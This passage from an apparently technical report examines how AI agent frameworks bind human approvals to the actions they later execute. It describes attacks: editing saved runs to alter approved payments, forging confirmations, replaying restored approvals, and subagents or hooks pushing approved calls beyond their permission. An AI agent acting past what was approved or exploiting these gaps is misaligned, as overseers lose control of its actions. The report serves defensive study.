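| Google ADK 2.12.0 | The proposed arguments, unless someone has edited the session store | Partial | Partial |
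| LangGraph 1.2.15 | The arguments in the saved thread at resumption | Fail | Partial |
| Agno 3.1.3 | The arguments in the saved thread at resumption | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | The arguments in a message history that the caller supplies | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, approval hook | The arguments as later hooks leave them | Fail, low severity | Pass |

Two of the three passes are little evidence of how a framework would handle a transfer that waits from Tuesday to Friday. AutoGen requires a new approval for every call, so no earlier approval carries forward. The SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, keeps the arguments on the tool's server, where the party answering the approval question can't alter them, but the server can put any text in the question. In a separate test, Kodathala and colleagues had a server request approval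 for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The two requests were identical byte for byte, and both payments ran once approved. Neither payload had changed, so this was a display mismatch, which the binding test doesn't cover.

The rows most relevant to deferred actions are the five where the approval is part of a saved run. Of these, only OpenAI's SDK passed the binding test. ADK got a partial result, and LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI failed.

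The audit tested each runtime's documented approval feature. Kodathala and colleagues say that a team could close several of the gaps by displaying the arguments carefully, giving each stored approval a one-time value and letting only a trusted service resume runs. So a failure in the table means that the developer has to supply the check, not that every product built on LangGraph will run a changed transfer.

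The audit also includes 32 cells that the researchers marked as judgments based on reading code or documentation and left out of their counts. These include every cell on how a runtime displays an action and on whether its records would convince an outsider. The researchers also prepared manual tests for three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run the tests, so the audit does not show how those products behave.

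ASU competes with these approval features, so Kodathala and colleagues have some incentive to find faults in them. But they published their probes and the exact versions they tested, so maintainers who disagree can rerun the tests. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) lists four other studies of the link between approval and execution.

### OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK and LangGraph compared

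OpenAI's SDK ties each tool call's identifier to one canonical payload. If the account number in the saved run changes by Friday, the arguments no longer match that payload and the SDK stops the run. The audit counts this as resistance to tampering by people who can write to the store. But OpenAI doesn't document any key or signature protecting the saved text, so someone who could rewrite the whole saved run might still be able to change both the arguments and the payload so that they match.

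The SDK also offers a standing approval, which lets a developer apply one answer to all later calls to the same tool for the rest of the run, even if the run is saved and reloaded. If the program stored the manager's answer this way, her approval of the supplier transfer would also cover any other transfer the agent proposed before the run ended. This is approval reuse, but a payload check would not report it because the developer chose to allow it.

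Google ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations that Kodathala and colleagues sent through its normal interface. A few months earlier, the same feature had a serious flaw. According to *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), ADK did not compare the arguments in a confirmation with those in the original tool call, so someone who could insert events into the session history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorization. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the publication date as 29 July and the severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-18236* (2026).

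Google has since released an update that tightens these checks, according to *CVE-2026-18236*, a notice from Action1, which sells patching software. Such a fix would explain the audit's five refusals, but the researchers did not test an older ADK release for comparison. ADK is still vulnerable to people who can write to the session store, because they can also alter the original call.

When the approval response arrives, LangGraph runs whatever arguments are in the saved thread at that moment. Anyone who can edit the thread before then can change the transfer, and the manager's plain "approve" will still release it. In late October 2026, LangChain's documentation still included an example email tool that lets the approval response replace the proposed recipient, subject or body. A reviewer can use this to correct an address, but the example doesn't check who sent the response, so another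 program with permission to resume the thread could make the same change.

Since version 1.2.12, LangGraph has been able to check an answer against a schema, which lists the fields the answer should contain and their types. The audited version had this feature. A schema can reject an answer in which the amount is a word, but it would accept 81,400 in place of 18,400, since both are valid numbers. To detect that change, the developer has to save a digest of the transfer when the manager sees it and compare it with a new digest after the pause.

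Another framework, Agno, pauses a run until someone approves or rejects the tool call, according to Agno's *User Confirmation*. An earlier public report had listed versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 as open to changes after approval. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same probe on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and found that a caller of the remote interface could still change the arguments after approval in all three. A company that checked only the published range would have thought 3.0.10 was safe. Version 3.1.3 had fixed a different fault, in which repeating an approved call ran it twice. The researchers did not contact the maintainers, and a later release may behave differently.

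### Restoring an old run can revive a used approval

The five runtimes with saved approvals also can allow an approval to be used twice. Each one marks an approval as used but stores the mark inside the saved run, so restoring an earlier copy of the run brings back the approval without the mark. In all five, the approved call ran a second time after the earlier copy was restored.

Restoring an old copy can be ordinary maintenance. Suppose the transfer runs on Friday at nine, the database fails at noon, and an administrator restores Thursday night's backup. The restored run shows the transfer as approved but not yet paid. Its account number and amount match what the manager approved, so a digest check passes, and the supplier gets another 18,400 euros.

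LangGraph lets developers return to an earlier state of a run to retry it or explore an alternative. According to LangChain's documentation, steps before the chosen point do not run again, but later ones do, including their calls to outside services. If a later step asks a question, the run pauses for a new answer. Many applications ask for approval in one step and act in the next, as LangChain's own example of a 500-dollar transfer does. A replay that starts before the approval step would ask again, but one that starts between the two steps would repeat the transfer without asking anyone.

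Kodathala and colleagues attribute this to the stored approvals having no one-time value or expiry of their own. A one-time value helps only if the list of used values is kept where restoring the backup won't overwrite it. Otherwise, the bank has to recognize the repeated instruction.

### What the saved approvals can prove

Kodathala and colleagues judged that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's saved state.

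An auditor can't tell from the approval field in a saved run whether the finance manager approved a transfer, because anyone who could write to the saved run could have set the field. In OpenAI's example code, the program approves a call by passing the pending item to a function, without giving the approver's name. An application that needs the name has to record it separately and link it to the exact payload.

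The executor can catch a changed transfer without such proof, but the missing record becomes a problem when the bank, an auditor or a court has to decide who approved what.

### Documentation on long waits

OpenAI, LangChain and Google all describe runs that continue once the person has answered the approval request. For a deferred action, the developer has to arrange the wait between the answer and the run time. With OpenAI's SDK, a program can mark the transfer as approved on Tuesday, save RunState with the approval inside it and resume on Friday. The SDK then checks the arguments just before the payment.

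In LangGraph, supplying the manager's answer resumes the run. The program can wait until Friday to supply it, or it can supply it on Tuesday and have the next step put the transfer in a separate queue. LangGraph does not control the arguments once they are in that queue, so detecting changes there depends entirely on the company's own scheduler and executor.

As of June 2026, Google's documentation labeled tool confirmation experimental and listed two ADK session stores that the feature did not support. One of them keeps sessions in a database, which would be an obvious choice for a wait of several days.

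OpenAI advises developers to store a version number for the agent or the SDK with each saved run, then load the run with matching code in case the software is updated during the wait. For its JavaScript SDK, it recommends installing two versions side by side. This keeps format changes from breaking saved runs, but it doesn't show whether someone has edited a run, since a run with an altered transfer can still have the right version number.

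Workflow services handle long pauses more fully. Temporal's software keeps long processes running through crashes. In one Temporal example, an agent can wait days for an answer, and the time limit on that answer survives a restart. That limit applies only to the answer, so the developer would have to add another for the approved action.

AWS's broader guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends asking for approval only when the risk justifies it, and using fixed rules to judge the risk, because hostile text could mislead a language model. The system should save the proposed action and the reasons for it before notifying the reviewer. If nobody answers in time, it should normally block the action. Afterwards it should log the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the notification and the response.

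A company could follow all of this guidance and still pay the wrong account on Friday, because the guidance doesn't call for comparing the approved values with the executed ones. The saved context would at least give an investigator a copy of the approved transfer. AWS is stricter about standing approvals, and says companies should not approve all future operations of one type without limiting their parameters. OpenAI's standing approval allows such unlimited approval within a single run, so a company that follows AWS could not use it for bank transfers.

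### How one team repaired its approval path

TYPO3, a content management system for websites, has an extension that runs language-model agents. A design record for the extension, *ADR-132* (August 2026), describes two faults the developers found in their own approval code.

When a person approved a tool call, the extension tried to store an approval record. If that failed, it wrote a warning and continued, so a destructive call could run without any stored evidence of who had approved it.

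The other fault concerned which calls an approval covered. The extension had two interfaces for approving the agent's pending calls. One checked a digest of the calls the person had reviewed, but the other accepted only the run's identifier and a yes or no, so a person could approve calls that it had never displayed.

Even the interface with the digest checked it too early, after reading the saved run but before claiming the run for execution. Between the check and the claim, another worker could claim the run, carry out the reviewed calls and let the agent continue until it paused with new ones. The first worker's claim would then succeed on the new calls, although the person had reviewed only the old ones.

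The repaired extension claims the run first, loads it again and compares the digest with the calls it is about to execute. Both interfaces use the same code to compute the digest, because two versions could become inconsistent. If the digest is missing or doesn't match, nothing runs, and the run goes back to waiting so the person can review the current calls. The extension also can't run a call that changes data until it has stored the approval record, and it treats any tool it doesn't recognize as one that changes data.

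The developers allowed some exceptions. A call that only reads data can proceed without a stored record, since blocking it would delay a harmless run. A rejection also takes effect if the log is unavailable. Otherwise, a person's attempt to stop a dangerous call would fail, and someone else could still approve the call.

The record is the team's own account of the repair, and the team reports no tests in it. The extension also executes calls immediately after approval, so its digest covers the time between display and execution, not a three-day wait. An executor for the supplier transfer could still use the same sequence on Friday: claim the transfer, reload it, compare it with Tuesday's digest, confirm that the approval record exists, and then pay. It would need a separate digest for each transfer, though. In the TYPO3 extension, one decision covers all pending calls, so under that design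 a correction to one transfer would also send the others back to the manager.

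## Experiments on checks made at execution

An executor can reload a queued action, confirm that its digest matches and still do something nobody approved, because the data the payload refers to has changed. Re-checking that data can detect the change, but there is little research on how well this works. Rashidi put only two of his 39 papers in the category for gaps between check and use, and most of the experiments below involve gaps of seconds, not days.

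### A deletion that grows from 412 rows to 9,806

Suppose an agent proposes deleting every customer who last ordered before October 2021. On Tuesday the query matches 412 rows. A data manager approves the deletion, and the scheduler holds it until Friday night, when few people use the database. On Wednesday the company imports the customers of a firm it has just bought. Their order histories will arrive later, so the import program enters 1 January 2000 as a placeholder for the last order date. By Friday night the same query matches 9,806 rows.

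Nobody has touched the stored command, so its digest matches and the manager's signature verifies. She signed a rule for choosing rows, which hasn't changed. The selected rows could have changed even without an edit. If the query had used "more than five years ago" instead of a fixed date, a few more customers would have met the condition each day.

Some of the original rows have changed too. Suppose 12 of the 412 customers placed an order on Wednesday or Thursday. Then 400 rows match on both Tuesday and Friday, 12 match only on Tuesday, and 9,406 match only on Friday. The executor should not delete the 9,406. It should probably keep the 12 as well, since the reason for deleting them no longer applies.

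One remedy is to run the query on Tuesday and store the 412 row identifiers in the payload. The digest then covers the identifiers, and no import can add to them. But the executor would still delete the rows of the 12 customers who have since ordered again. If the command also checks that each listed customer's last order is still old, it deletes only 400 rows. The designer has to decide beforehand whether approval to delete 412 rows also covers deleting only 400 of them.

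The system can also record a version for each row, such as a counter that the database increases at every edit. On Friday the 12 returning customers would show up as changed, but a customer who had only corrected her telephone number would too, unless the version covers only the columns that matter for the deletion. The versions of the 412 rows don't cover the rest of the table, so the executor still has to delete by identifier instead of running the query again.

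A cap on the row count needs only one stored number. If the manager had approved at most 450 rows, the executor would count 9,806 matches on Friday and stop. The cap would prevent the worst outcome here, but it can't distinguish one set of 412 rows from another. If the import had added 200 matching customers and another job had removed 200 of the original ones, the count would still be 412.

The data can also change between the comparison and the action. If the executor counts the rows and then sends a separate delete command, the import could finish between the two. To avoid relying on an outdated count, the executor can use a database *transaction*, which groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. It deletes the rows inside the transaction, reads how many the database removed, and commits only if the number is acceptable. Otherwise it rolls the transaction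 back and the rows stay. Counting before deleting isn't always safe even inside a transaction, because under the default settings of several common databases the two commands can operate on different data. An executor that counts first on those databases needs locks or a stricter setting.

| Remedy used alone | Result on Friday | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the row identifiers | Deletes the original 412 rows | The 12 customers who have returned |
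| Record row versions | Stops because 12 of the 412 rows have changed | New matches, if the executor runs the query again |
| Cap the count at 450 | Stops at 9,806 | A different set of 450 rows or fewer |
| Check and write in one transaction | Prevents changes between the final check and the deletion | Everything that changed since Tuesday, without a stored value to compare |

The remedies work best together. On Tuesday the approval service could store the identifiers and last-order dates of the 412 rows. On Friday the executor would use one transaction to lock those rows, compare their dates with the stored ones, delete the rows that still qualify, check the number deleted and commit.

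### Conditional writes and stale plans

Web services can combine the check and the write in a single request. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, lets a server attach an *entity tag*, or ETag, to each version of a resource. A program that reads a supplier's record on Tuesday might receive the tag "v17". On Friday it sends an update with the header `If-Match: "v17"`, and the server makes the change only if the record still has that tag. Otherwise, the server returns a "precondition failed" error and changes nothing. A database command can do the same by updating a supplier's row only if its version number is still 17. If the command changes no rows, the record is different or gone.

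A *conditional write* updates a resource only if its current tag matches the one sent in the If-Match header. This leaves no gap between the check and the update as long as the server does both in one indivisible step. A service that ignores the header will carry out the update anyway, so the developer should send an outdated tag as a test and confirm that the service rejects the update.

A conditional write usually protects only the resource that the request changes. For the supplier transfer, the record that might change is in the company's accounting system, but the payment happens at the bank, which can't evaluate the accounting system's tags. Unless the payload stores the account number itself, the executor has to read the supplier's record, compare it with Tuesday's values and then call the bank. The record could still change in the short time between the read and the call.

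Terraform, a program from HashiCorp for creating and changing cloud infrastructure, applies a similar check to a batch of changes. An engineer uses it to produce a plan, which lists every server, database or network rule it would create, change or delete. She can save the plan in a file, have a colleague review it, and apply that exact file later. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of the infrastructure it manages, with a serial number that increases when the contents change. The saved plan includes the state that Terraform used to make it. If someone applies other changes in the meantime, the serial number in the plan no longer matches the one in the current state file, and Terraform rejects the plan as stale. The engineer then has to make a new plan and have it reviewed.

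This is close to what a deferred action needs, but using a single version number for everything has two drawbacks. A change to an unrelated server makes the plan stale, even if the approved changes would still have the same effect. If somebody changes a server directly through the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same, so the saved plan passes the check.

### An email to a list with new members

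Suppose a manager approves an email about branch closures to the list "regional managers", which has 38 members on Tuesday. By Friday, one member has left the company, and an assistant has added two new managers and an outside consultant. The payload still names the same list, so its digest matches, but the email would now go to 40 people.

Storing the 38 addresses on Tuesday would prevent the email from reaching the consultant, but it would also leave out the two new managers and include the one who has left. A digest of the sorted addresses would show that the membership had changed, though the executor would need a saved copy of the list to identify the changes. A cap on the number of recipients helps much less than it did with the deletion, because a single wrong recipient can cause harm. A cap of 40 would let this email through.

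A transaction can't help either, since nobody can roll back a sent email. The executor can come fairly close by looking up the list's members once, comparing their addresses with the stored ones, and sending to exactly the addresses it compared. If it checks the members but then sends to the list's name, the mail server looks up the members again and may find different ones.

How strict the comparison should be depends on whom the manager meant to email. If the email announces branch closures, she probably approved sending it to those 38 specific people. The executor should then stop the email if an address has been added, but it can drop anyone who has left. If the email is a routine reminder, she may have meant whoever holds the job on Friday, in which case she would want the changed list to be used. The approval record should state which she meant, because the list's name doesn't make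 that clear.

### Shortening the gap between check and action

When no single request can combine the check with the action, the executor can at least run them closer together. Lilienthal and Hong tested this and two less direct countermeasures. They drew their benchmark from AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed tasks that test hostile instructions or have fewer than two tool calls, leaving the 66 they labeled by hand, including the 56 vulnerable ones. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

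One countermeasure has a model rewrite the user's request before the agent plans its work. For example, a request to check a user's permissions and then delete a folder becomes a request to delete the folder only if the permissions hold at that moment. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the tasks were already so explicit that rewriting left the agent little choice of tools.

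Another countermeasure, *state integrity monitoring*, monitors the sequence of tool calls, not the state itself. Before a run, GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels pairs of tools that could form a check followed by a dependent action. During the run, a program detects those pairs, stops the call and alerts the user. The method detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions alone provided too little information because they omit the user's request and the rest of the plan.

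*Tool fusing* replaces a labeled pair with one tool that performs both operations without running the model in between. In the Slack tasks, it cut the average gap between the operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Another program can still make a change in 0.07 seconds, although Lilienthal and Hong call the result atomic. The fused tool also has to repeat the right check. In one logged task, the agent read messages in several channels to find a question about a coffee mug, then replied in the channel that contained it. The system fused the reply with a request for the list of channels, although the agent had chosen the channel from the messages.

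With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, under which 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The monitor alone would find about that share, since 14 percent of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12 percent of 66. The combined result therefore probably covers only sequences the monitor could detect.

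*Atomicity for Agents* tests an actual re-check on web pages. Its benchmark has nine constructed pages and five live websites, including eBay and Google Sheets. In one case, the agent has to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is deciding. All ten browser agents failed every case with a changing value or an expiring code. Three of them resisted layout changes because they select a button by its identity on the page, not its position on the screen. Frozen row identifiers likewise keep the action on the right target, but the target's contents may still have changed.

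The countermeasure uses built-in browser functions to record changes in the page while the model selects an action. Just before the action, a program checks this record and, if it finds any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers added the check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced at least one failure without the check, and none did with it. A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle.

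These results show that the agent avoided the wrong action, but not that it finished its task. The constructed pages all changed at the critical moment, so a program that canceled every action would have scored just as well on them.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. To estimate the risk, the researchers assumed that planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every value equally likely, and that whoever controls the page picks one moment to change it. If the remaining gap is *w* and *w* < *b* − *a*, the best possible chance of hitting it is

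*w* / (*b* − *a*).

With *w* = 0.13 and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, that is 2.6 percent. In practice the change fell in the gap less often: twice in 1,000 trials when it was made at a fixed moment, and three times in 1,000 when it was made at random moments.

This protection depends on the unpredictable planning time, which a scheduled action doesn't have. If the executor always starts the transfer within half a second after nine o'clock, *b* − *a* is 0.5, and the same formula gives 26 percent. If the start time varies by less than the remaining gap, the chance under the model is 100 percent. Scheduled actions therefore need conditional writes more than browser agents do. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes a version for browsers, in which the agent would submit a click with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant part of the page, and the browser would click only if the condition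 still held. Browsers don't currently offer this.

### Approved calls with wider effects

A re-check can't reveal a problem that already existed when the person approved the action. In *Approval Laundering*, the working draft with the repository hook, Wang measured such problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tasks were harmless and contained no hostile text. Each test had a fixed permission, and most had a marked resource that the agent could reach only by exceeding that permission. Wang tested six classes of failure, one of them in two versions, with 19 or 20 valid runs each.

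Wang distinguishes calls outside the approval from approved calls with wider effects. Let *G* be an approval, *c* a call, and *σ* the state of the computer, including its installed scripts. A call is outside the approval if *G* doesn't allow *c*, for instance because a different agent makes it. An approved call has wider effects if *G* allows *c* but

*E*(*c*, *σ*) ⊄ Perm*G*(*c*),

where *E* is the set of effects that occur and Perm*G*(*c*) the set that the approval permits. A program can often detect a call outside the approval by comparing recorded fields. When an approved call has wider effects, all of those fields match.

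The table gives the rates for each class, with Wang's 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column comes from a test of Approval Token, Wang's prototype defense.

| Class | What happened | Affected runs | Interval | With Approval Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A subagent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 75–99% | 0 of 19 |
| Temporal | The agent used an approval attributed to an earlier session | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 0 of 20 |
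| Tool, different tool | The agent tried to reach the network through an unapproved tool | 0 of 19 | 0–17% | 0 of 19 |
| Scope | An approved test command read a file outside its stated scope | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved save included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 26–66% | 8 of 20 |
| Tool, same name | An approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | Not tested |
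| Semantic | The description left out the file that the command used | 2 of 20 | 3–30% | 2 of 20 |

The delegation, temporal and different-tool tests involve calls that the approval did not cover. The scope and same-name tests, and nearly all the argument failures, involve approved calls with wider effects. The semantic test concerns display mismatch, but it checks only whether the description mentions the file, not whether a reader would misunderstand the description.

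Approval Token is a keyed hash over seven fields: the approver, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the permission and the expiry time. A small program checks each shell command or web request before it runs and blocks it unless a stored token matches. Wang evaluated the token mainly by replaying 118 recorded runs through this program, so the agent's behavior was identical with and without the check.

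The token stopped all the delegation cases because the subagent had its own identifier, which Claude Code recorded but didn't compare with the approval. The token also stopped all the cross-session cases, but Claude Code's standing permissions contain no session identifier, so Wang had to put an invented earlier one in the token. The replay therefore shows that the token rejects a mismatch, but Wang didn't capture a real approval from one session being used in another. Six live runs, three for each class, gave the same results.

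The scope cases and most of the argument cases got past the token because none of its seven fields had changed. The approved test command ran exactly as written, but a script it started read the extra file. The hook added a file to the approved save in the same way. The token blocked one argument case, in which the agent had added a harmless status command, so the command no longer matched the approved text. In a live run with the token active, the agent issued the approved command unchanged, and the hook still added the file.

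Wang points out that comparing the computer's state at approval and at execution wouldn't have caught these cases either, because the hook and scripts were in place before the approval. Someone would have had to examine what the command would cause on that computer before approving it. Wang did not test this.

Wang constructed all the environments, as with the hook, and defined what each approval permits without asking users what they thought they were approving. The study covers one product with one model, and the runs were not fully independent, because each began with the same plugins and a summary of an earlier session. Wang tried to repeat the tests with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but found no approval step for individual calls in its scriptable mode. The token's effect on useful work is also unclear, because none of the six live sessions completed its task after the token blocked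 a call, and Wang didn't test whether the token would let a legitimate delegation through. Wang had not yet submitted the draft, dated 22 September 2026, for review.

In a database, the executor can examine a command's effects before they become permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, which runs the approved command in a transaction and leaves the transaction open. Its triggers, small programs that run whenever a table changes, record every write, including those made by the company's own triggers. EffectMatch compares these writes with the approved changes, then commits the transaction if they match and rolls it back if they don't. In the paper's example, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but an existing trigger also creates a notification. The command matches the approval exactly, but EffectMatch finds the extra row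 and undoes both changes.

For the customer deletion, the same method would show all 9,806 deleted rows. If the database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, the method could also show those deletions, which a count of customer rows would not include.

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks, using triggers to add a write, remove a row or alter a value. Ordinary execution and a rule that inspected only the submitted command both committed all 27 faulty results. EffectMatch committed none of them and accepted all nine correct runs. It also rejected all 117 faulty results in twelve simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks.

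The researchers planted these faults and wrote the expected results by hand. A company would also have to specify the complete expected result in advance, which is easier for one invoice than for a large clean-up. EffectMatch locks the affected tables from its first read until it commits or rolls back, so other work on them may have to wait. It can't take back an email or a bank payment, so for outside services like these it checks the available evidence afterwards and blocks dependent work if the result is wrong or uncertain.

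### Which state to re-check

Checking everything would stop many actions for no good reason. Suppose each of the 412 customer rows has a 0.1 percent chance per day of a harmless edit, such as a new telephone number, and that the edits are independent. The chance that no row changes in three days is

0.999^(412 × 3) ≈ 0.29.

A check that requires all 412 rows to be unchanged since approval would therefore stop about 71 percent of such deletions because of harmless edits. A check that compares only the last-order dates ignores edits such as a new telephone number, and an alarm usually means a customer has ordered again.

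A useful criterion for re-checking a value at execution is whether a different value could have changed the decision to approve. That value may not appear in the payload. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each request a 1-credit transfer from different accounts. Either transfer is acceptable by itself, but together they exceed the limit. The total spent therefore needs a re-check, even though neither payload contains it.

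Peng's system, MasuGate, requires a list of the data that each policy reads and each action changes. It coordinates only actions whose lists overlap, so a transfer by one team needn't wait for a transfer by another. In an experiment with 256 competing requests, policy checks that read the total beforehand allowed about 80 requests on average. Methods that combined the check with the spending allowed exactly 50. An ordinary hand-written transaction was just as accurate as MasuGate. MasuGate's main advantage is that the company can change its rules without rewriting the transaction.

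MasuGate can also reserve part of the budget on Tuesday for a payment that waits until Friday. Other payments then can't use that money, but it goes unused for three days. Without a reservation, MasuGate evaluates the payment again when the approval request is resolved and may refuse it even though a person has approved it.

The executor should re-check some facts for every action. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends a single indivisible check, just before execution, of the digests of the object and the policy, the approver's authority, any revocation, the single-use limit and the permitted scope. For the supplier transfer, the executor should also check the supplier's current account number, whether the company has blocked the supplier, and whether the invoice is already paid. A change to the supplier's web address shouldn't stop the payment.

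A short list of facts causes fewer false alarms, but the executor won't detect changes to any fact the designer left out. MasuGate has this limitation too, and its guarantee also fails if an administrator's script changes the budget without going through the system.

The experiments provide few figures on false alarms. *Atomicity for Agents* uses a page monitor that ignores cosmetic changes, such as a new background color. The paper acknowledges that advertisements and other harmless updates can still stop an action, but it does not measure how often this happens.

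Zhang and colleagues duplicated a write in 36 runs, and in 27 the final data was still exactly as approved. EffectMatch accepted those 27 and rejected the other nine. A simpler rule, which discarded the result whenever a tool returned an error, accepted all nine wrong results and rejected 12 correct ones. In a larger test with 618 correct runs, the simpler rule rejected 21 in which the agent had recovered from an error, while EffectMatch rejected none. The larger test was easier for EffectMatch, though, because the expected results were saved copies from earlier correct runs. In a separate test with live agents, EffectMatch ignored the order of items in a shopping cart and the identifiers the shop assigned to new items, since neither affected what the customer had ordered.

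The executor can sometimes carry out part of an action after a failed comparison. If the data manager agreed on Tuesday to leave out customers who had returned, the executor can skip the 12 who had returned and delete the other 400 rows. But if it is about to run the original query and finds 9,806 matches, it should delete nothing until a person has looked at the new result.

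## Asking again before execution: tests of people and models as approvers

When a re-check finds a difference, re-confirmation asks a person whether the action should still run. This helps only if the person notices what is wrong, and experiments show that people often don't.

### When to ask and what to show

A company can ask for approval again on every queued action, on those that fail a re-check, or only on those with a material difference, meaning one that could have changed the original decision. Asking about every action might reveal a change that the re-check's designer didn't anticipate, but it also sends the finance manager many requests in which nothing has changed. Asking after every failed re-check would also send her harmless edits. Under a material-difference rule, the system would log those edits and ask her only about changes to things like the account number or the amount.

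Designers of agents face a similar choice about first approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the survey of 21 production systems that Kodathala and colleagues cite, found several approaches. Claude Code's default mode asked about every action. Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode let actions run inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and asked only when an action would reach beyond it. Devin, another coding agent, comes closest to re-confirmation, because the user approves a plan and later reviews the finished code.

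*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that decides whether to ask the user for confirmation based on an action's consequences. By default, agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. A company could likewise list the fields that always need the manager's approval when they change, whatever preferences she has set.

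If the executor first prompts the manager at nine on Friday, she has no time to ring the supplier, but if it prompts her on Wednesday, the supplier's record can change again after she answers. Running the re-check on both Thursday morning and Friday solves most of this problem. The first run leaves a working day to sort out any difference, and the second compares the current values with her latest approval, so only a change made in the last day would need an urgent answer.

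Showing the manager only what has changed in the transfer saves her from searching for it, but leaves out anything that was wrong from the start. If Tuesday's screen showed a trade name that two companies share, the stored payee could be the wrong company, but it would be the same on Friday and so wouldn't be listed. Showing the full payload, with old and new values side by side wherever they differ, is safer. Nobody can read all 9,806 rows of the customer deletion, so the screen should give the counts (400 still matching, 12 gone, 9,406 new) and a sample of the new rows. The sample would quickly show that the new rows all have the same order date, 1 January 2000.

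A second approval needs its own record, bound to the new payload. The system should cancel the first approval at the same time, because otherwise the company has two valid approvals for one payment.

### If nobody answers

Suppose the supplier's account number changed on Thursday night and the manager is on a plane on Friday morning. The executor can *fail closed*, holding the transfer until she answers, or *fail open*, making the transfer without her answer.

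Let *p* be the probability that the new account number is wrong, *L* the money lost if the transfer goes there, and *D* the cost of paying a genuine supplier late. Paying without an answer costs *pL* on average, and holding the transfer costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Holding is cheaper when

*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*).

With *L* at 18,400 euros and an assumed late fee of 200 euros, the threshold is about 1.1 percent. An account number that changes between approval and payment seems suspicious enough to exceed that threshold. If late payment would cost 5,000 euros, for instance because the supplier would stop a delivery, the threshold would rise to about 21 percent and the answer would be less obvious. The calculation assumes that nobody can recover the money.

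Failing closed is therefore a sensible default for payments, but a poor plan for deadlines the company can't miss, such as payroll. The company should prepare for those by asking earlier and naming a deputy who can answer. If the approved payload contains the old account number, the executor could also pay that account as approved, although this fails if the supplier really has closed it. The customer deletion can wait until the next night, so it hardly needs these arrangements.

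The system should record a missing answer separately from a refusal, because a refusal ends the action while an unanswered transfer stays in the queue. If the manager answers two hours late, the executor must repeat the re-check, since the data may have changed in the meantime.

### Bank customers and altered transfers

Online banking provides the closest evidence about people as approvers, because customers enter a transfer and then confirm the details the bank received. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) studied confirmation through a separate channel. In the version they tested, the bank texts the customer the transaction details and a one-time code. The customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the computer has altered the transfer,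 the altered account number appears in the message.

In *Display Security for Online Transactions*, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010) report that about 21 percent of the customers they tested failed to notice when half the digits of the account number had changed. When only one digit of eight had changed, 61 percent of the altered transfers went through. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so the precision of these percentages is unclear. The researchers expected people to do worse with international account numbers (IBANs), which are much longer.

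People can also check a transaction against the wrong source. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices using the confirmation method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number. The false number appeared on the customer's confirmation device and on the web page that asked for the code. Many participants compared the device with the web page instead of the invoice, so they saw matching numbers. A majority didn't verify their transactions at all. Participants with a technical background, or with experience of several confirmation methods, were more likely to notice the change.

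The manager could make the same mistake on Friday. If she compares the re-confirmation screen with the supplier's record, and somebody has changed that record, the two will match. She needs to check the screen against the invoice, or against Tuesday's approval record from a store that the queue's writers can't edit.

In *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking*, Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (2017) report that 28 percent of participants in a study at the Technical University of Berlin used the confirmation code without checking the amount or the IBAN. Slides from the same project (TU Berlin, 2017) suggest one reason. Participants tried codes sent by text message and codes from a small card reader that picks up the transaction details from the computer screen. The reader often failed to pick up the details, and getting it to work took all of the participants' attention. Once it worked, they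 finished quickly. The researchers called this tunnel vision. A more secure device can make checking worse if it is awkward to use.

*IntegriScreen* (2020) tested a system that visually monitors what a person enters on a possibly compromised computer. In a preliminary study with 56 simulated attacks of four types, only one type succeeded against more than one participant. That attack changed three characters of the IBAN while the participant was copying it from a sheet, and IBANs have no pattern that would make a wrong character easy to notice.

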